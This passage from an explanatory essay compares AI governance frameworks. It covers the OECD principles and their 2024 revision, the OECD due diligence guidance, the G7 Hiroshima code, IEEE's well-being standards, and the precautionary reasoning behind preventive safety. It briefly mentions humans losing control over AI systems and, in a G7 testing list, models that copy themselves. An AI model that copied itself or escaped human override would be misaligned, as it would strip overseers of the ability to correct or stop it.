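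The OECD applies the word "unreasonable" to safety risks but not to human rights. Its clause that AI actors should respect human rights has no exception for systems with large benefits. This matters for people like the bank's loan applicants, who bear the risk while somebody else gets most of the benefit. A lender couldn't defend discrimination against them simply by pointing out that the software saves money. The OECD is therefore closer to UNESCO on rights than on safety.

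### What the 2024 revision changed

The OECD revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, partly to clarify that the definition covers generative AI, which produces "content". In May 2024 it changed the principles.

| Subject | 2019 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The safety principle covers foreseeable misuse | The human rights principle also calls for safeguards against use outside the intended purpose and against intentional or accidental misuse |
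| Override and decommissioning | Human determination is an example of a safeguard | People must be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system when needed |
| Information integrity | No mention | AI actors address misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI, while respecting freedom of expression |
| Environment | Protecting nature is an example of a good outcome | Environmental sustainability becomes an explicit aim |
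| Business conduct | No mention | AI actors adopt responsible business conduct and cooperate with suppliers and users |
| Risk management and traceability | Part of the safety principle | Part of the accountability principle |

The clause on overriding systems came partly from a worry about more advanced AI. In explaining the change, the OECD referred to discussions of humans losing control over AI systems, a key topic at the AI Safety Summit that the UK held in November 2023. This is slightly at odds with the blog post about the revision, which says the principles address "tangible AI risks" such as cybersecurity and privacy violations rather than hypothetical scenarios. An override is useful against both kinds of risk, so governments that disagree about the larger danger can still agree to require one.

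The OECD moved risk management to accountability because managing risks and keeping records are necessary for fairness, privacy and transparency as much as for safety. The move also shows that comparing principle sets by their headings can be misleading. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, had matched the requirements in AI rules around the world to the OECD's principles. When they updated the matching, the share under accountability rose to 32 percent and the share under safety fell, even though the rules themselves hadn't changed.

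One change to transparency ran counter to the others. In 2019, the OECD said that people adversely affected by a system should be able to challenge its outcome based on "plain and easy-to-understand information". It now asks for plain language in the explanation for everyone the system affects, but only "where feasible and useful". People who want to challenge an output should still get the information they need to do so, but the OECD no longer says that this information should be easy to understand.

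The addition of responsible business conduct may prove the most practical change, because it connects the AI principles to the OECD's older guidelines for multinational companies. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Google, praise the revision for this in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*. They argue that companies in retail, healthcare or finance already know these general frameworks, and that using them reduces the number of "similar-but-slightly-different" rules a company has to follow.

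### From principle to due diligence

The OECD turned this connection into a procedure with its voluntary *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It published the guidance on 19 February 2026 (Petterson, *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*) and released it at the India AI Impact Summit (AusNCP, *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, 2026). The guidance is meant for companies that supply data, money or computing power for AI, companies that develop and operate AI systems, and companies in any industry that use them.

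One of the OECD's scenarios illustrates the procedure's six steps. Company X sells software that monitors workers through cameras, emails and internal messages, and can flag those who seem tired or often make negative statements about their employer. Company A, which has reportedly been fined for unlawful union busting, buys the software for a warehouse. Managers there use its sentiment analysis when dismissing people they believe are organising a union.

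The OECD uses this scenario only to explain who is responsible, but Company X could have applied the whole procedure as follows:

1. **Embed responsible conduct in policies and management.** Company X puts a senior manager in charge of AI risks and decides in advance what counts as a low, medium or high risk. It also makes sure that its sales staff aren't rewarded only for closing deals.
2. **Identify and assess harms.** It looks for the areas of greatest risk, and consults workers and trade unions about them. It also checks its customers, so Company A's fines should trigger a closer look before the sale.
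3. **Cease, prevent and mitigate harms.** It could refuse the sale, remove the feature that flags negative statements, or prohibit this use in the contract. If it has already sold the software, it can threaten to withhold updates and customer support.
4. **Track the results.** It checks whether the restrictions work in practice, for example by commissioning an audit or by finding out whether warehouse workers can complain safely.
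5. **Communicate.** It publishes the main risks it found, how it ranked them and what it did about them, with allowance for trade secrets.
6. **Remedy harm that has occurred.** It helps to put the dismissed workers back in the position they would have been in. This could mean getting their jobs back, compensation for lost earnings, an apology and changes that prevent a repetition.

The steps overlap in practice, and a company repeats them as its systems and customers change.

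What a company must do depends on its connection to the harm. If it causes the harm, it must stop and provide a remedy. If it contributes, it must end its contribution, remedy its share and use its influence over the others involved. The OECD judges that Company X contributes because the intended use of its product was likely to cause harm, it built in too few safeguards, and it sold to a customer with a bad record. In a variation, a university gets the same software for a study of productivity and then uses it to secretly monitor its own staff. Company X does not contribute in that case because it had no good reason to expect the monitoring.

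The weakest connection is a direct link through a business relationship. The OECD's example is a company that trains a system to detect skin cancer on images bought from a supplier, whose workers suffered psychologically from labelling graphic pictures. The buyer didn't cause or contribute to this harm, but it should press the supplier to improve. If it keeps buying and does nothing, it may become a contributor. These categories address what a developer owes to people whom somebody else harms with its product, a question that the medical duty of non-maleficence leaves open.

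The OECD's procedure is mainly about finding and reducing harm to people, society and the environment, and benefits play a small part in it. When a company chooses a safeguard, the OECD suggests that it consider weighing the safeguard against other risks and the benefits of using the system. If significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already occurring, the company should stop both development and deployment until it can manage the risks. This is much stricter than "reasonable risk" might suggest, although the company doesn't have to stop for a severe harm that is merely possible.

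### Ranking harms by severity

A company that supplies a general-purpose model may have thousands of customers and can't investigate them all at once. The OECD tells companies to start with the most significant risks, judged by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Severity depends on the harm's scale, its scope and whether it can be remedied.

| Factor | What it measures | One of the OECD's examples |
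|---|---|---|
| Scale | How grave the harm is | A court uses AI to determine the length of prison sentences |
| Scope | How far it reaches, such as the number of people affected | A biased system leads a welfare office to cancel aid for thousands of families |
| Irremediability | How far it is impossible to restore people or the environment to their earlier state | A chatbot recommends self-harm to a user |
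| Likelihood | How probable the harm is | A fifth of a chatbot's users report that it shares violent content |

Allison-Hope and colleagues trace the three components of severity to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Considering all three components can lead to a different ranking from counting victims. The welfare office's mistake affects thousands of families, but the office can restart the payments and make up most of what it owes, even if some families have gone into debt in the meantime. The chatbot may affect only one person, but nobody can undo a suicide. A company that looked only at scope would deal with the welfare system first, but irremediability gives it a strong reason to start with the chatbot.

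The OECD provides no formula for combining the factors. If a system has one unlikely but very severe risk and one likely but milder risk, the company should monitor both and be ready to respond to the one it considers more significant at the time. It should also be able to show that its ranking is credible, and the OECD recommends consulting the people affected and publishing the criteria. Two companies could still rank the same pair of risks differently.

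The ranking sets the order in which a company deals with harms. Once it has handled the most significant risks, it should move on to the smaller ones. The OECD calls this "a standard of improvement" rather than of perfection, and expects more from a large company than from a small one. UNESCO's demand for measures to preclude every possible harm sets no such order.

A company can't tell from the ranking when the remaining risk is low enough. The OECD leaves companies to set their own risk thresholds, so the procedure doesn't make the word "unreasonable" any more precise.

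OECD Watch, which took part in the campaign by civil society and unions for stronger guidance, considers the final text useful but was disappointed that it does not identify the many human and environmental risks of AI. The OECD avoided tying the guidance to particular risks so that it would not go out of date. It did include a box of high-risk uses taken from other frameworks, such as sorting job applications and giving mental health advice to minors. The box helps, but a company that would rather not find a particular risk is freer to overlook it than it would be under a mandatory list.

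The guidance adds most to other frameworks on remedies, its sixth step. The OECD cross-references each step to other frameworks so that a company already following one can see what it has covered. It found related provisions in 18 frameworks for the first step but in only seven for the sixth, and the EU's AI Act is not among the seven. Anyone who believes a company has ignored the guidelines for multinationals can also complain to a National Contact Point, an office that handles such cases in the country where the company operates or is based. The office offers mediation and must issue a final statement, but the procedure is consensual, so it depends heavily on the company's willingness to take part.

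### The G20 and G7 versions

The OECD's wording spread quickly beyond its members. In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted the Recommendation, leaders of the G20 group of major economies welcomed the G20 AI Principles, drawn from the OECD text, at their Osaka summit. China and India belong to the G20 but have not adhered to the OECD's text. The G20 version has the original 2019 wording, with risk management under safety and no clause on overriding or decommissioning a system.

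The G7, a smaller group of wealthy democracies, built on the OECD's principles with guidance for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Its Hiroshima process produced guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct. The G7 leaders (2023) welcomed both documents in a joint statement and promised to keep them up to date. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) dates the code to 30 October 2023 and describes it as voluntary.

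The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* consists of eleven actions. The first is to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with testing by outsiders as well as by the developer, so that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks". The phrase comes from the OECD, so its appearance here is not independent support for the standard. But the G7 was much more specific about what to test for:

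- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and violations of privacy
- disinformation and other threats to democratic values and human rights
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city, community or field of activity

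The other actions include monitoring for misuse after release, publishing reports on a system's capabilities and limits, sharing information about incidents, and protecting the model from theft. The ninth action is to prioritise AI that addresses problems such as climate change and disease, so the G7 kept the OECD's interest in AI's benefits.

The code also sets a limit that the OECD's principles lack. Under the code, organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that damage democracy, do particular harm to people or communities, help terrorists, encourage criminal use, or "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The G7 calls such systems "not acceptable".

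The G7's sentence does not mention benefits. A model might greatly speed up the search for new drugs but also make it substantially easier to design a dangerous virus. Under the OECD's standard, its developer could argue that the risk is reasonable given the lives the drugs would save. Under the G7's sentence, a substantial risk to safety is enough to rule the model out, so the developer would first have to reduce the risk, perhaps by removing the dangerous knowledge or restricting who can use the model.

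The limit is less firm than it sounds, because the G7 did not define "substantial" or say who decides, and the words "in ways that" let a developer claim that its own way of building a risky system is acceptable. The EU's bans, by comparison, name particular practices and are legally binding. The G7 did commit to developing tools, with the OECD and others, to monitor whether organisations follow the code.

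### Is "unreasonable" too vague?

An obvious objection to the OECD's position is that it does not define "reasonable". A developer that wants to release a system will usually judge its risks reasonable, and the people the system may harm have no agreed standard for disputing that judgment.

According to the OECD's explanation of its safety principle, existing rules in areas such as consumer protection already identify what counts as an unreasonable safety risk, and governments have to determine how far these rules apply to AI. This is a fair description of the law. In the United States, for example, Congress set up a product-safety regulator in 1972 to protect the public from "unreasonable risks of injury", without listing all the risks it meant. Negligence law likewise requires people to take reasonable care, and judges work out what that means in particular cases.

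One well-known version of the test comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 decided a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. A person is negligent, on his account, if they fail to take a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L):

B < P × L

Suppose a developer could spend $100,000 on a safeguard that would prevent an accident with a 1 percent chance of causing $20 million in damage. The expected loss without the safeguard is $200,000, which is more than the safeguard costs, so leaving it out would be negligent. If the chance is only 0.1 percent, the expected loss falls to $20,000, and the developer may reasonably do without it.

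Courts rarely apply the formula so mechanically, and many harms have no obvious price. But it shows that "reasonable" can mean something without a fixed limit on risk, and it shows what a judge or regulator needs to know. For cars, they have accident records and decades of earlier decisions. Governments have been able to add rules for AI on top of these. As examples of preventing unreasonable risks, the OECD mentions Austria, Germany, Denmark, Japan, Lithuania and the United Kingdom, which passed or amended laws on the use of self-driving cars.

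The comparison is less reassuring for a new kind of system, because nobody may know whether the chance of a serious failure is 1 percent or 0.1 percent, and in the example above that difference reverses the answer. Another difficulty is that, under the OECD's principles alone, the developer judges its own risks, usually before anyone outside the company has seen the system. In a negligence case, the injured person can bring the evidence before a court that has no stake in the product and can order the developer to pay.

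## The well-being-by-design position of the IEEE

IEEE holds that ethics belongs in early design decisions, such as what a system records, what it optimises and who can switch it off. Developers make these decisions long before an injured person takes them to court. Engineers build to a list of requirements, and testers check the product against the same list. If a company values privacy but never writes a requirement for it, the product will protect privacy only if a programmer happens to choose the right default setting.

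Developers also put values into products without meaning to. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000TM*, compare two voice assistants from 2017. When a user said "I am so sad", the American version of Amazon's Alexa replied, "I wish I had arms to cuddle you." The assistant from the Russian company Yandex replied, "No one said life is a fun event." Alexa's answer offers comfort while Yandex's encourages toughness, and children who grow up with one or the other may learn different things about sadness. Neither answer breaks a rule on privacy, fairness or safety, so a team working only from a standard list of AI principles might never notice that it had chosen which values to build in.

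The other half of the argument is about what counts as success. In the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), IEEE notes that a system can be legal, profitable and safe to use without improving anyone's well-being. A video app that keeps a teenager awake until two in the morning might pass every safety test, and a developer who measured only faults and revenue would not learn about the lost sleep. Spiekermann and Winkler add that fully implementing the usual principles, such as fairness and privacy, is not enough to call a system ethical, because the system might still have no good purpose.

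### The eight General Principles

Hundreds of experts worked on the first edition over three years. It expresses their views, which are not necessarily IEEE's official policy. They considered "AI" too vague and wrote about "autonomous and intelligent systems" instead. They divided the duties between creators, who design and manufacture a system, and operators, who have the expertise to run it. The European expert group named the first edition as a source of inspiration.

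1. **Human rights.** Systems should respect, promote and protect internationally recognised human rights, and should always remain subordinate to human judgment and control.
2. **Well-being.** Creators should adopt increased human well-being as "a primary success criterion".
3. **Data agency.** People should be able to access their data, share it securely and keep control of their identity. IEEE suggests personal software that would decide, case by case, who may process which data and why.
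4. **Effectiveness.** Creators and operators should provide evidence that a system works and suits its purpose.
5. **Transparency.** People should always be able to discover the basis of a particular decision. A care robot, for example, could have a button that makes it explain what it just did.
6. **Accountability.** A system should provide an unambiguous rationale for its decisions, and public records should make it possible to find out who is legally responsible for it.
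7. **Awareness of misuse.** Creators should guard against "all potential misuses and risks" of a system in operation.
8. **Competence.** Creators should specify the knowledge and skill that safe operation requires, and operators should make sure they have it.

The OECD does not rank its principles, but IEEE suggests an order for its own. It places human benefit "within human rights" and puts benefits to people and nature ahead of commercial considerations. A company therefore couldn't defend a violation of rights by citing a rise in average well-being, or excuse a fall in well-being with higher profits. IEEE calls well-being "a primary success criterion", not the only one, so a project can have other criteria.

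Under IEEE's unusually specific effectiveness principle, creators should define valid measures of how well a system meets its objectives, make the results easy for users, safety certifiers and regulators to obtain, and explain how to respond to them. If the measurements come from a sample, creators should report the sampling error. They should also design systems so that results from many places can be combined, for example to assess a whole fleet of self-driving cars of the same model as well as a single car. UNESCO also wants AI methods to have sound scientific foundations, but IEEE asks for evidence from actual use.

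Competence matters because people stop questioning decisions that a machine makes every day. UNESCO wants a human being to make the final decision in matters of life and death, but a nurse who can't tell when a program is likely to be wrong adds little protection. Under the IEEE's principle, the program's creator would tell the hospital what the nurse needs to know, and might add warnings, restrict some functions to experienced staff or make the program shut down in risky conditions. The hospital would need a written policy on who may use the program and when they might have to overrule it.

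IEEE's principle on misuse is stricter than the OECD's, which covers only foreseeable misuse. Nobody can list every possible misuse of a general-purpose system, so a literal duty to guard against all of them would be impossible to meet. Under IEEE's milder recommendations, creators should know the methods of misuse and design systems "to minimize the opportunity for these". The remaining recommendations are about educating the public, lawmakers and police, which is useful but puts part of the burden on people who didn't build the system.

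### The chapter on artificial general intelligence

The 2016 draft included a chapter on the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, but the 2019 edition does not. In the acknowledgements, IEEE attributes this to "timing reasons", which also kept out chapters on autonomous weapons and extended reality. The missing chapters could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or another IEEE publication once they had passed IEEE's review. IEEE does not appear to have since published the chapter on general intelligence.

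The omission leaves a gap because that chapter contained IEEE's warnings about more capable systems. The eight principles apply to every kind of system, and several would help with a highly capable one, but none defines when a system has become too dangerous to release.

IEEE has since returned to safety in more general terms. *The IEEE Global Initiative 2.0 on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, a page by IEEE's standards association (IEEE SA), announces a report that would go beyond mitigating risks and make a "Safety First Principle" part of design from the start. IEEE SA also plans toolkits to promote a "do no harm" philosophy. The report does not seem to have come out yet. These plans would bring IEEE closer to both UNESCO and the preventive-safety position.

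### From values to requirements with IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000 is a procedure for finding out which values a system affects and building them into its design. Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* reports that IEEE approved it on 16 June 2021, after the working group replied to more than a thousand comments. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022* (2022), the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it in November 2022. The standard has four main processes (exploring the context, eliciting and ranking values, writing ethical requirements, and designing against risks) and another to keep the work transparent.

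The organisation first has to commit time, money and support from its leadership. It also appoints a Value Lead, who knows enough about moral philosophy and engineering to guide the discussion. Managers and developers share responsibility for ethics, so the Value Lead isn't in charge of it.

The team then studies where people will use the system and whom it may affect. It brings representatives of these groups together and asks them three questions, each from a different tradition in moral philosophy:

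- **Utilitarianism:** If many people used this system, which human, social, economic or other values would it affect, for better or worse?
- **Virtue ethics:** How would it affect people's character in the long term?
- **Duty ethics:** Does it affect any personal principles or values that the team considers important enough to preserve in society?

If the local culture has a different philosophical or spiritual tradition, the team should add a question based on it.

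People usually answer with particular worries or hopes, such as not wanting a company to sell recordings of their voice. The team groups these under core values, which are central to the system and typically wanted for their own sake. In this example, the core value would be privacy, and not having recordings sold would be one of its "value qualities", the specific forms it takes. Since people seldom think of everything, the team adds the missing qualities from law and philosophy.

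Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. Spiekermann and Winkler reproduce the seven criteria, which are, in slightly simplified form:

1. Stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm.
2. The organisation does not use people merely as a means to an end.
3. Its leaders can take responsibility for the ranking according to their own personal principles.
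4. It respects any ethical principles that it has adopted.
5. It can commit to the ranking in its business mission.
6. It preserves the environment as far as possible.
7. It considers existing ethical guidelines.

"Unnecessary harm" is closer to the OECD's "unreasonable" risk than to UNESCO's demand to preclude harm.

Each quality of a core value then becomes an ethical value requirement, a statement of what the organisation or the system must do. Some requirements need only a management decision, such as hiring enough staff to answer calls for help. For the others, the team identifies what could prevent the system from meeting the requirement and designs a control against each threat. If the system is especially risky or involves a critical value such as health, the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, and records the risk that remains. A document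 called the Value Register links every control to the value it protects, so anyone with access to it can see why the team made a particular choice.

### A worked example: privacy in a care robot

Suppose a company is designing a robot for older people who live alone. The robot fetches things, reminds its user to take her medicine and calls for help if she falls. It also has a camera so that relatives and care workers can check on her. In an interview, an 82-year-old woman says she would hate her son to see her getting dressed.

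| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Core value | Privacy |
| Value quality | Nobody watches the user without her agreement |
| Ethical value requirement | The user can stop all viewing easily, at any time and without help |
| Test | After one demonstration, at least 19 of 20 users over 75 can close the camera shutter unaided, and images stop within two seconds |
| Threats | She can't reach the button from her bed; a fault leaves the camera on while its light is off; her son reopens the shutter remotely |
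| Controls | A second button on a wristband; a light on the same circuit as the camera; a shutter that only she can open |

The numbers are invented, but the example shows the method's advantage. Two engineers could argue at length over whether the robot "respects privacy", whereas they can run this test in an afternoon and agree on the result. Spiekermann and Winkler treat informed consent the same way. They first specify that consent must be easy to give and that laypeople must understand the information, then recommend adding measurable thresholds that testers or certifiers can check.

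Even if 19 of the 20 testers succeed, the true share among all such users could plausibly be as low as 75 percent, and under IEEE's effectiveness principle the company should report that uncertainty. The test also shows only that a user is able to close the shutter, not whether she will feel free to do so if her son objects or if the care agency visits less often when it can't see her. The company could deal with the agency through a contract, but the son's objections would be harder to address.

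The ranking of values matters when the user falls while the shutter is closed. A team that put safety above privacy might let care workers open the shutter in an emergency. A team that put privacy first might detect falls with a motion sensor in the wristband, which sends no images. The team has to choose between the two values only if the wristband misses more falls than the camera, and it should make that choice before the robot is in anyone's home.

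### Measuring the results with IEEE 7010

A robot can meet all its requirements and still leave its user lonelier, perhaps because her son now looks at a screen instead of visiting. IEEE 7010, a recommended practice published in 2020, is meant to detect such effects on well-being. IEEE's recommended practices are less stringent than its full standards. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues, who belonged to the group that wrote the practice, explain in *IEEE 7010* (2020) that the practice defines well-being as lasting physical, mental and social flourishing, in which people's economic needs are met and the natural environment thrives.

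The assessment covers twelve domains: affect (people's moods and emotions), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government (which includes human rights), psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. For each domain, IEEE 7010 lists sample indicators from established research, and a company chooses those that suit its product.

For the care robot, the five activities would look like this:

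1. **Analyse the product and consult people.** The company asks users, relatives and care workers what effects they expect or have noticed.
2. **Choose indicators.** It might select loneliness, sleep, satisfaction with life, the number of visits, and the working hours of carers. For each indicator it records the source, the domain, the reason for the choice and any adaptation.
3. **Plan and collect data.** It surveys users before they get the robot and at intervals afterwards, along with similar people who don't have one.
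4. **Analyse the data and improve the product.** If users with the robot have fewer visitors than the comparison group, the company might change how the video calls work.
5. **Repeat.** It refines the indicators and the product as it learns more.

The comparison group matters because older people's health and social lives change anyway. If users become lonelier over a year but similar people without the robot become even lonelier, the robot may have helped.

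The assessment can require a company to collect more personal data. Schiff and colleagues mention facial expressions, physiological data and mouse clicks as possible sources, and acknowledge a potential tension with privacy. IEEE 7010 is not a data protection standard, so the company has to follow other rules for that, such as the EU's data protection law.

### Certification and newer standards

In 2019 IEEE recommended that qualified agencies certify these systems, with public authorities taking part in or controlling the process. It now has its own certification programme, IEEE CertifAIEd. Assessors train in the programme's ethical criteria, and a successful organisation receives a certificate and a mark. According to IEEE SA's *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS)*, these demonstrate "the organization's effort" to offer users a more trustworthy experience, which is a weaker claim than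 that users are better off. IEEE SA also presents the mark as a way to differentiate a product and increase its adoption.

IEEE has published several related documents in the past two years. IEEE SA's *PARs Under Development*, a list of current projects and recent standards, includes IEEE 7012-2025, on machine-readable privacy terms. This standard is a step towards data agency because it is meant to let people propose their own terms to an online service instead of accepting the service's. IEEE 3119-2025 is about buying AI and automated decision systems. IEEE 7014.1-2026 covers emulated empathy in general-purpose AI that acts as a partner to its user, which is the choice that Alexa and Yandex's assistant illustrate.

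Other work is still in progress. P7022 will set requirements for trustworthy generative and agentic AI in businesses. P7010.1 will help companies apply IEEE 7010 to their social and environmental goals. According to StandICT.eu's *IEEE P7010.1*, it sets no metrics of its own and points to well-known indicators instead. In June 2026 IEEE approved P7025, a project on digital humanism that includes human well-being among its principles. It will also offer example indicators, according to IEEE SA's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Digital Humanism Principles*.

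IEEE SA's page *IEEE Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* still lists the 2021 version of IEEE 7000 as active.

### Results from the case studies

Most of the evidence on IEEE 7000 comes from people who helped write the standard. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group, and Winkler was a member. They report that participants in three case studies each named 16 to 19 values on average. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students of innovation management identified 54 ways the platform could violate values and 63 values it could promote. Spiekermann and Winkler also report that the method detects ten times more potential harms than ordinary development.

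These numbers suggest that the three questions are good at producing ideas. They don't show how many of the harms were serious or likely, whether the company prevented them, or whether patients were better off afterwards. A long list can even distract a small team from the two or three problems that matter most.

In another telemedicine case study, the company had already fixed its business purpose when the ethical analysis began, and its managers were reluctant to change it. Their reluctance supports IEEE's argument for starting early, but it also suggests that the method has the least influence on companies whose business model is the problem.

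The strongest endorsement comes from the chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma, an online platform for young people. In an interview with Spiekermann, he estimated that the method changes 80 to 85 percent of how one designs a system, and said he would "definitely use it again". His view is encouraging because he had to do the work, but it is one manager's opinion, given to one of the method's creators.

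Other researchers have begun to adapt the method. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) used the method's concepts to analyse conversations with a career-counselling chatbot, identifying the values that mattered in them and tracing each failure to a characteristic of the system. This is an audit of an existing product rather than a design process, but it could be useful to the many companies that have already released chatbots.

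IEEE 7000 is difficult in practice for companies that build on somebody else's technology, because they need partners that will give them access to their systems. Spiekermann and Winkler concede that such partners are often hard to find and suggest that a company may have to build a component itself. That is realistic for a consent screen, but few companies could replace the large language model inside their product.

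Schiff and colleagues had no case studies of IEEE 7010 to report when the document came out in 2020, so they offered hypothetical ones on self-driving cars and healthcare robots.

### Measuring well-being well enough

Sceptics can argue that well-being is too vague and too hard to measure to serve as a criterion of success. Scholars disagree about whether it consists mainly of feeling good, living a flourishing life or having good relationships with others. A product may also improve one domain and worsen another, and indicators alone can't be used to decide whether better sleep makes up for fewer visits. In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) list the difficulty of measuring how ethical a system is as a challenge for their method.

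Working out what caused a change is harder still. Suppose the maker of the care robot asks people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and the robot raises the average by 0.2 points. Individual answers vary much more than that, with a standard deviation of perhaps 2 points. A common rule of thumb for the number of people a study needs in each group is

n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

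which here gives 16 × (2 ÷ 0.2)² = 1,600 people with the robot and another 1,600 without it. A start-up with 200 customers couldn't tell the improvement from chance. A social media company with millions of users easily could, but it might struggle to find a comparison group that its product hasn't affected.

Schiff and colleagues accept that linking changes in well-being to a particular product is difficult, both conceptually and empirically. They argue that this is a reason to improve the assessment rather than abandon it. Companies already judge their products by profit and usage, and governments judge progress largely by economic output. None of these is a good measure of how people's lives are going, and the OECD and national statistics offices have spent years developing better measures.

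The reply is convincing about whether to measure, since even a small survey can reveal a large and unexpected problem, such as most users having stopped going out. It is less convincing about whether measurement can show success, because a company that chooses from dozens of indicators will probably find one that has improved and could report only that one. Choosing the indicators before the product is released and publishing all the results would make this harder.

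### Who chooses the values

The other objection is that a process standard lets the company with the most to gain make the most important decision, which is what values its system must respect. A team that follows IEEE 7000 does not start from a fixed list of these values. The company also picks the stakeholders, and its executives help rank the values. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), which compares several frameworks, describes the IEEE 7000 series as voluntary and "highly developer-centric".

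Spiekermann and Winkler defend the open list because fixed lists can make a team overlook what matters in a particular setting. Their example is a fashion shop that wanted to track the location of its older customers indoors. Students who had read a list of principles that included privacy named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. Other students, who had not read the list but had gone to the shop and talked to customers, found that the customers cared most about getting help quickly and would share their location in return. The comparison shows the value of asking customers, but it can't show that the list caused the difference, because only the second group had met any customers.

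It also illustrates the danger, since a shop that wants to track its customers has an incentive to conclude that they don't mind. Spiekermann and Winkler reply that the ranking criteria bring in outside expectations, including human rights and the law. Privacy would then rank above helpfulness, or at least high enough for the system to comply with those expectations. In Europe this is a substantial safeguard, but it comes from data protection law and would apply to the shop even without IEEE 7000. Where the law is weak, the criteria require the company only to "consider" existing guidelines.

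Requiring stakeholders to agree that the system is good for society could give them something close to a veto. How much this protects them depends on who takes part and what happens if they disagree. *Towards a Value-Complemented Framework for Enabling Human Monitoring in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a factory where workers want to be able to withdraw their consent to monitoring, while managers want to hold employees accountable for accidents they cause. The paper takes IEEE 7000's criteria as a basis for deciding between the two, but leaves developing a method to future work. Each side could argue in good faith that its ranking meets all seven criteria. If they can't agree, only the managers can go ahead anyway, although the Value Register would at least record the workers' objection.

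## The preventive-safety position

The maker of a care robot can put it in people's homes and correct its faults as they appear. This works when each failure is small enough to recover from and slow enough to respond to.

Supporters of preventive safety worry about harms that are very large or impossible to reverse. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of Claude's developer, Anthropic, covers biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Governments would learn from such an attack only after it had killed millions of people. If a thief copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the developer can't get the copies back or add new safeguards to them.

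Speed is a separate problem. If AI systems take over most AI research, dangerous abilities that would have taken years to develop could appear in months. Evidence of this acceleration may also come late, because test scores show it only after the research behind them is finished. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic has told investors it has in the past noticed such an acceleration only afterwards.

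This is a good argument for not waiting for proof, but it applies only to harms that are severe and either irreversible or very fast. It also doesn't show that any such harm is likely. Supporters say a serious possibility is enough, which raises the question of how to act on a possibility nobody can measure.

### Weak and strong precaution

Environmental policy has dealt with that question for decades through the precautionary principle. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. They agreed that if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it.

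This is a weak form of the principle. It applies only to serious or irreversible damage, requires the measures to be worth their cost, and rules out just one excuse for doing nothing. A government could still decline to act because a measure was too expensive.

Under a strong form of the precautionary principle, an activity may not go ahead until someone has shown it is safe. The UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature includes a version of this rule, that activities should not proceed if their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, issued by a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. UNESCO's demand for measures to preclude any possible harm from AI is close to the strong form, and in one respect broader, since it includes small harms.

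### A release with an unknown chance of disaster

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model that would bring a benefit of 100, in whatever units one likes, but might cause a disaster with a loss of 1,000,000. If *p* is the probability of the disaster, the expected result is

100 − (*p* × 1,000,000)

The release breaks even when *p* is 1 in 10,000. But suppose competent experts' estimates of *p* range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100.

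| Probability of disaster | Expected loss | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | +99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | −9,900 |

The release is clearly worthwhile on the first estimate and a terrible idea on the last. Weighing benefits against harms can't settle whether to release, because the answer depends on the one number nobody knows.

An economist could average the estimates, weighting each by its chance of being right. Even with only 1 percent on the pessimistic estimate and 99 percent on the optimistic one, the expected result would be about −1, so averaging tends to favour caution when the possible loss is this large. But there is no more evidence for the 1 percent than for the original estimates, and an economist who chose 0.1 percent would approve the release.

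**Weak precaution** can guide decisions about safeguards. Suppose a filter costs 10 and makes the disaster ten times less likely. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the original probability is above roughly 1 in 90,000, which is true across much of the disputed range. Under weak precaution, the developer can't refuse the filter merely because the experts disagree. However, the expected result with the filter still ranges from about +90 to −910, so weak precaution doesn't settle whether to release the model.

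**Strong precaution** does settle whether to release the model. The developer has to withhold it until the release can be shown to be safe. If "safe" means that the probability of disaster is below the break-even point, the developer needs evidence that rules out the higher estimates. If "safe" means that disaster is impossible, the position is very hard to defend, because the developer could never release the model, even if every expert agreed that the probability was 1 in a million and society gave up an expected gain of 99.

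Preventive safety, as companies and governments practise it, usually falls between the two. Developers take precautions before they know how likely harm is, and they stop if the precautions aren't good enough.

### From precaution to capability thresholds

A developer can't measure the probability of a catastrophe by trial and error. To be 95 percent confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, one would need about 30,000 independent trials without a single catastrophe. Developers therefore test for something they can observe, which is whether a model has the abilities that a catastrophe would require. The procedure has five steps, illustrated here with biological weapons:

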